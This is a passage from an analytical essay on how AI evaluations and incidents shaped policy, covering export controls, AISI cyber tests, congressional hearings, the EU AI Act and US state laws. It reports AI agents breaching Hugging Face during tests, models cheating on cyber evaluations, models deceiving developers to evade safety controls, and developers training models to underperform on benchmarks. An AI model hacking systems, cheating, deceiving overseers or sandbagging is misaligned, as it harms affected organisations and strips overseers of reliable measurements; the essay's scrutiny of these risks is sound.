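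Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Reuters saw the letter, and Dawn carried its report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This concern about who might use the models presumably rests on some judgment of what the models could do, but the reported reason includes no evidence for it.

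Much of the record is not public. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and were not legally required to. It is also unclear what persuaded officials to lift the restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

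The cause of the September accord is harder to establish. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The summer's incidents may have influenced these measures, which address how companies control their models, the main failure in July. This is an inference from the accord's terms and timing.

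California's lawsuit has the clearest link to an incident. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards. OpenAI says in its own report that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It also says that its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A court would have to decide whether this makes the attack legally foreseeable.

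Politicians can also cite an incident to support a plan they already had. On 23 July, two House members introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and named the Hugging Face attack as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's draft was dated 13 July, three days before anyone disclosed the attack.

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day of AISI's December report and told organisations to reassess their defences. This is the only step in the table for which officials clearly cited a demonstration. None of the stated reasons involved an exam or a contest ranking.

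### How early the tests gave warning

AISI's graded tests tracked the rise in models' hacking skill and gave useful warning of it. The institute has measured cyber ability since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, but by April 2026 one could take over a simulated network of a small company. That month, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, AISI warned that more such models would probably follow and urged organisations to install security updates and control access properly.

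Counting completed steps showed progress earlier than counting full successes could. If an agent completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time and never recovers from a failure, it will finish only 3% of its attempts. At 96% per step it will finish 27%, and at 98% it will finish 52%. A pass-or-fail test would therefore show almost no progress until the agent was close to succeeding often.

The institute underestimated the pace of progress, though. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An official using the November estimate would have expected task length to double by the following July, but at the February rate it would more than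 triple.

The limit on how much text a model could process during a task may have contributed to the error. AISI made the February estimate with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) but allowed 100 million in its April network tests. It has since found that raising such limits changes both measured ability and how fast it appears to be growing. The agents that drove the July attack used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning.

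Criminals' use of the technology took longer to show up. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

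The timing fits another of AISI's measurements. In July, AISI reported that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that lag, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November. This is only suggestive, because the NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which earlier models might have been able to exploit too. Organisations that followed AISI's advice in April had about five months to prepare.

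The tests gave much less warning about the models' conduct. On 21 July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, but OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack the same day. The earliest known warning came from OpenAI's own systems in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had been a surprise.

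The public also got little advance warning from Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and the Astra models solved every completed run, with no published results in between. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, so OpenAI could have learned the result in time to act on it, but the public report appeared about two weeks after launch.

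## What legislators cited and what the laws measure

On 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam result, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI. Nobody mentioned the bar exam, or any other human exam that an AI had taken, in the spoken testimony, according to a transcript published that day (Hendrix, 2023). If the result had influenced legislators, the hearing was a likely place for it to come up, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a witness and the two senators who led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, were former state attorneys general.

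A few remarks came close to discussing exam scores. Blumenthal listed "the homework done by ChatGPT" among the things that could feel like novelties. Altman proposed that independent auditors check models against safety thresholds and "percentages of performance on question X or Y". Gary Marcus, another witness, warned that scientists learn less about a model's accuracy from a test if the model's training data already contained the test material. He was arguing that companies should have to disclose their data, but his point is also a good objection to exam scores.

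Altman also told the senators that GPT-4 was "good at doing tasks, not jobs". Nobody at the hearing had claimed that GPT-4 could beat most would-be lawyers, but his remark would have been a sensible answer to that claim.

### Cloned voices and fake polling places

The senators used their own trials of the technology as examples. Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

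Three other senators described their own experiments. Marsha Blackburn had asked for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks, and wanted to know who would pay him. Amy Klobuchar's office had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling station in Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to a made-up address. Mazie Hirono's staff had asked for a speech in her voice about the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and the result was so good that she joked about whether she still needed her staff.

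Each experiment illustrated a harm that the senator could legislate against, such as impersonation, copyright infringement or election fraud. A legislator who cited a bar exam percentile as a sign that AI could affect lawyers' work would still have to explain who might get hurt and how.

The senators gave many other reasons for acting, and jobs were prominent among them. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman responded about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Near the end, Hawley listed the risks he had heard: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's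 behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He left out weapons and loss of control, although Altman had raised both.

### Two later hearings

The same subcommittee met again on 12 September 2023 to discuss Blumenthal and Hawley's plan for an AI law. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), contains no spoken reference to an AI's exam score either. Hawley spent much of his time on children. He pressed Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot from 13, and brought up an incident in which the chatbot had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Klobuchar described a scam in which a fake voice had asked a Marine's family for money. When Hirono asked which jobs AI would take, Smith's example was taking orders at a fast-food drive-through.

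On 17 September 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the future of AI. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) records that one witness, Samuel Hammond, compared AI's abilities with people's. Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that models which could barely write coherent English five years earlier could now "reason through Ph.D.-level math problems". He did not name an exam or give a score. He wanted to show how fast AI was improving, and he added that systems able to prove new theorems would still struggle with things people find trivial.

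Hammond relied more on METR's time horizons. He told the subcommittee that GPT-5 could do tasks that take engineers 2 hours and 17 minutes, and that AI might handle a full working day's task within 8 to 14 months. He didn't mention that METR's figure was for a 50% success rate. His forecast was, if anything, too cautious, since METR's estimates had passed a full working day by March 2026.

No member of the subcommittee followed up on the time horizon. Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, asked about electricity and about when AI would start building its own successors. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, talked about graduates at a job fair in his district who had studied computing and could not find work. Mace also brought up AI and the law, saying that she was suing someone who was using ChatGPT as his attorney and that she expected to win.

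The table compares the reasons for concern that came up in the three hearings.

| | Senate, May 2023 | Senate, September 2023 | House, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on a human exam | None | None | None, but one mention of "Ph.D.-level" problems |
| Jobs | Mass unemployment | Drive-through workers | Technology graduates and office staff |
| Fraud and deception | Cloned voices, false election information | Deepfake adverts, scam calls | Voice clones used against older people |
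| Children | Harmful chatbot advice | Minimum age for Bing's chatbot | Education, but not safety |
| China | Losing America's lead | Surveillance, Microsoft's work in China | Computer chips and electricity |
| Weapons and attacks | Drones, biological agents | Engineered viruses | Attacks on infrastructure |
| Loss of control | Models that copy themselves | Emergency brakes for critical systems | AI that improves itself |

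Three hearings are a small sample, and legislators also get information from witnesses' written statements, staff briefings and private meetings with companies. The day after the September 2023 hearing, technology executives were due to attend a closed forum with senators, where exam results may have come up. Still, the public record suggests that exam results weren't a leading argument for legislation, because members could have cited them but chose other examples.

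### Higher scores, less appetite for rules

Exam scores rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, but support for regulation did not rise with them. In May 2023 Altman agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the government should license powerful models and be able to revoke the licence. On 8 May 2025, he and other technology executives urged the Senate Commerce Committee to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Altman now thought requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guesses that he was representing his business and adapting to the changed political mood.

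OpenAI's models had become much better at exams between the two hearings, yet the 2025 hearing was no more anxious than the earlier one. Politics and competition with China evidently affected the urgency of policy more than exam scores did.

Some hearings that year did take catastrophic risk seriously. thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes a summary of one at which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark testified. The summary lists three challenges: competition with China, the risk that a country developing superintelligence loses control of it, and mass unemployment.

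In 2026 legislators responded mostly to security concerns and incidents. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues called for action on a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The same week, senators called for AI rules after Anthropic researchers issued safety warnings (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026).

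Even these warnings did not produce agreement in Congress. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee and identified OpenAI as the most supportive company. A day later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

Another set of Senate hearings was planned after a test of whether AI systems would refuse a dangerous request, rather than after an exam. Government watchdogs asked the four most-used AI platforms to plan a terrorist attack in the United States, and all four produced proposals. The incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee then began preparing hearings, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. The test is weaker evidence of uplift, since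 a chatbot can write a plan that would never work.

### Deciding which models to regulate

A law needs a rule for deciding which systems it covers, and exam scores could have directly affected that rule. Senator Jon Ossoff asked about such a rule at both 2023 hearings. In May, Altman told him that the easiest rule would use the amount of computing power that goes into a model. Altman preferred capability thresholds, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

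In September, Smith said that general ability is a poor guide to danger. He asked Ossoff to imagine that GPT-4 could do 10,000 things well, while a small model from a university could do only four. If one of the four was designing a virus that could spread around the world, the small model would need controls too. Ranking the two models by exam average would put them in the wrong order of danger. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, suggested looking at how people use a model, because an error in choosing a medical procedure matters far more than one in setting a building's temperature.

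Legislators have mostly chosen Altman's easy option. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

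A common rule of thumb gives a rough figure for a language model:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, just over the European threshold. The developer can work out this figure before training begins, but cannot get an exam score until there is a model to test.

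Computing power is only an indirect measure of ability, though. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer calculations, and a model below the threshold may still have dangerous abilities in a particular area. To address this, the Act lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

### Benchmarks and autonomy in the EU law

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for such a designation:

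- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end-users

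An exam result would fit only the fifth criterion, which also covers how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Annex sets no pass mark and does not weight the criteria. The Commission could consider a bar exam score, but it would also have to consider whether the model can act without supervision.

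The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. It therefore compares models with other AI systems rather than with people, and the standard rises as those systems improve. This avoids having to decide which humans to use for comparison, but a model can fall behind the most advanced ones without becoming less dangerous.

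Benchmarks could also help a company avoid the extra duties. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and low scores would be obvious evidence. This could give a company that would normally advertise high scores a reason to prefer low ones, and it could train the model to do badly on the relevant questions.

### The American state laws

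California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also defines the models it covers by computing power. Its "frontier" models are those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure. The model in the example above would need about eight times as much training computation to qualify. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework.

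SB 53 refers to human ability in its description of the harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

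"Expert-level" could be hard to interpret. A lawyer could cite models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test to argue that the models' help was expert-level, or cite the laboratory trial with novices to argue that it wasn't. The developer would have to publish a framework either way, because computing power and revenue trigger that duty.

Other duties depend on events. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Because this rule depends on what the model has done, a modest score doesn't exempt the developer.

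New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Both laws, like California's, target a small group of large companies, regardless of how their models score on exams.

California had considered a benchmark trigger before. As introduced in 2024, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and any model likely to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as one trained at that scale in 2024. The benchmark clause would have covered smaller models as training methods improved, but developers would not have known which benchmarks counted or how close a score had to be. Legislators removed the clause and added a training cost threshold of $100 million. Newsom vetoed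 the bill, partly because he thought rules based on size could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

Capability tests still matter under SB 53, but the companies choose them. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has reached a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Exams such as the virology test can enter the legal system through this framework, which the company writes and must then follow.

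### Bills that compare AI with people

One definition of ordinary AI in US law already refers to human abilities. The definition, in the defence spending act for 2019, includes systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". This wording is vague, but that does little harm when the definition only has to separate AI from other software. The vagueness becomes a serious problem if a legal duty begins at a particular level of human ability.

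Blumenthal and Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people's cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. A system qualifies only if it meets all three conditions or could easily be modified to do so.

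Suppose a regulator applies the second condition using a list of 20 cognitive tasks, of which 12 resemble exam questions and eight are long projects with unclear instructions. An AI beats the average adult at all 12 exam-like tasks and two of the projects, so it meets the condition with 14 out of 20. If the regulator compares the AI with specialists instead, the AI might win at eight of the exam-like tasks and none of the projects, and would not meet the condition.

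The mix of tasks matters just as much. If the list has four exam-like tasks and 16 projects, and the rates are the same as before, the AI beats the average adult at all four exam-like tasks and four of the projects, which is again 8 out of 20. The same AI now matches people in a minority of tasks instead of "most" of them. The regulator would also have to decide whether succeeding half the time counts as matching a person, which is the same choice METR faces with its time horizons.

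At the House hearing, Representative Eric Burlison quoted the mathematician Irving John Good, who described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". This definition is stricter, and its "all" and "any" leave little room for argument. But a system could be extremely dangerous while people still beat it at a few things, and a law that used Good's definition would not yet cover it.

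The bill would require developers to submit a system to a federal evaluation programme if its training took more than 10^26 calculations. The sponsors seem to have avoided basing this main duty on their own definition of superintelligence. Evaluators would instead use the definition to decide what to look for. This is a reasonable use of a human comparison, because evaluators can report several results and explain their uncertainty, whereas a legal trigger must be either met or not met.

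### Advice from the Commission's own researchers

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, have examined whether benchmarks are reliable enough for this kind of work. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies from the previous ten years on benchmarks' shortcomings. These included models that had seen the questions in training, poor documentation, failure to separate real differences from noise, tests that poorly measured what they claimed to measure, and companies gaming the results. The researchers also criticised the field for mostly testing text models once, in isolation, although people increasingly use AI that handles images and sound and works with other software.

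Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected criticism, so their review can't show how common these faults are. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks is a better guide to that. Eriksson and colleagues also mention commercial pressure, which gives companies a reason to compete for the top score even on benchmarks that measure little about safety. They conclude that people trust benchmarks too much. This matters to their employer, the Commission, which must consider benchmarks under the AI Act and can add new ones.

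Noise alone could make a fixed threshold easy to escape. Suppose a duty applies to any model that scores at least 80% on a test of 100 questions. A model that would get 82% right in the long run has about a 25% chance of scoring below 80% on a particular set of questions. If its developer runs three fresh versions of the test and reports only the lowest score, the chance of escaping the duty rises to about 58%.

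A regulator could reduce this problem by running the tests itself, keeping the questions secret, using more of them and counting every attempt. The regulator would still need evidence that the test predicts the danger in question. An exam can help regulators decide which models to examine first, but the review gives them good reason not to base a model's legal status on one score.

### How much did the exams matter?

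Supporters of exam comparisons could argue, with some justification, that the comparisons made a vague subject concrete and drew attention to it. Officials saw exam results in the UK government's paper for the Bletchley summit and near the top of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hawley said in May 2023 that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". The bar exam headlines contributed to that public awareness, but so did ChatGPT itself, which millions of people had tried by then. The senators talked about what they had done with ChatGPT rather than how it had scored on exams.

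It is hard to blame exams for drawing legislators' attention to professional work and away from catastrophic risk. Jobs did get a great deal of time, and Blumenthal even took Altman's warning about human survival as a worry about employment. But Blumenthal compared AI to the industrial revolution, Smith talked about drive-throughs, and Subramanyam had met the unemployed graduates in person. Unemployment is also a familiar political subject that affects voters directly, so it would probably have dominated without the exam results.

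The evidence suggests that exam results had little influence on the text of laws. None of the laws discussed here uses a human exam score to trigger a duty, and neither does the federal bill to let AI prescribe drugs. Legislators used computing power, revenue and incidents, which companies can count or report without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The EU law leaves room for exams only under a criterion that also includes autonomy.

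This doesn't rule out an indirect effect on whether legislators wanted a law. A senator might have read about the bar exam result in March 2023, become interested in AI and never mentioned the exam in public. But any such effect would have to be fairly weak, because Congress was slow to act. In September 2023 Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Three years later, after AI had scored close to the maximum on the medical licensing exam and reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, Congress was still arguing about what to do.
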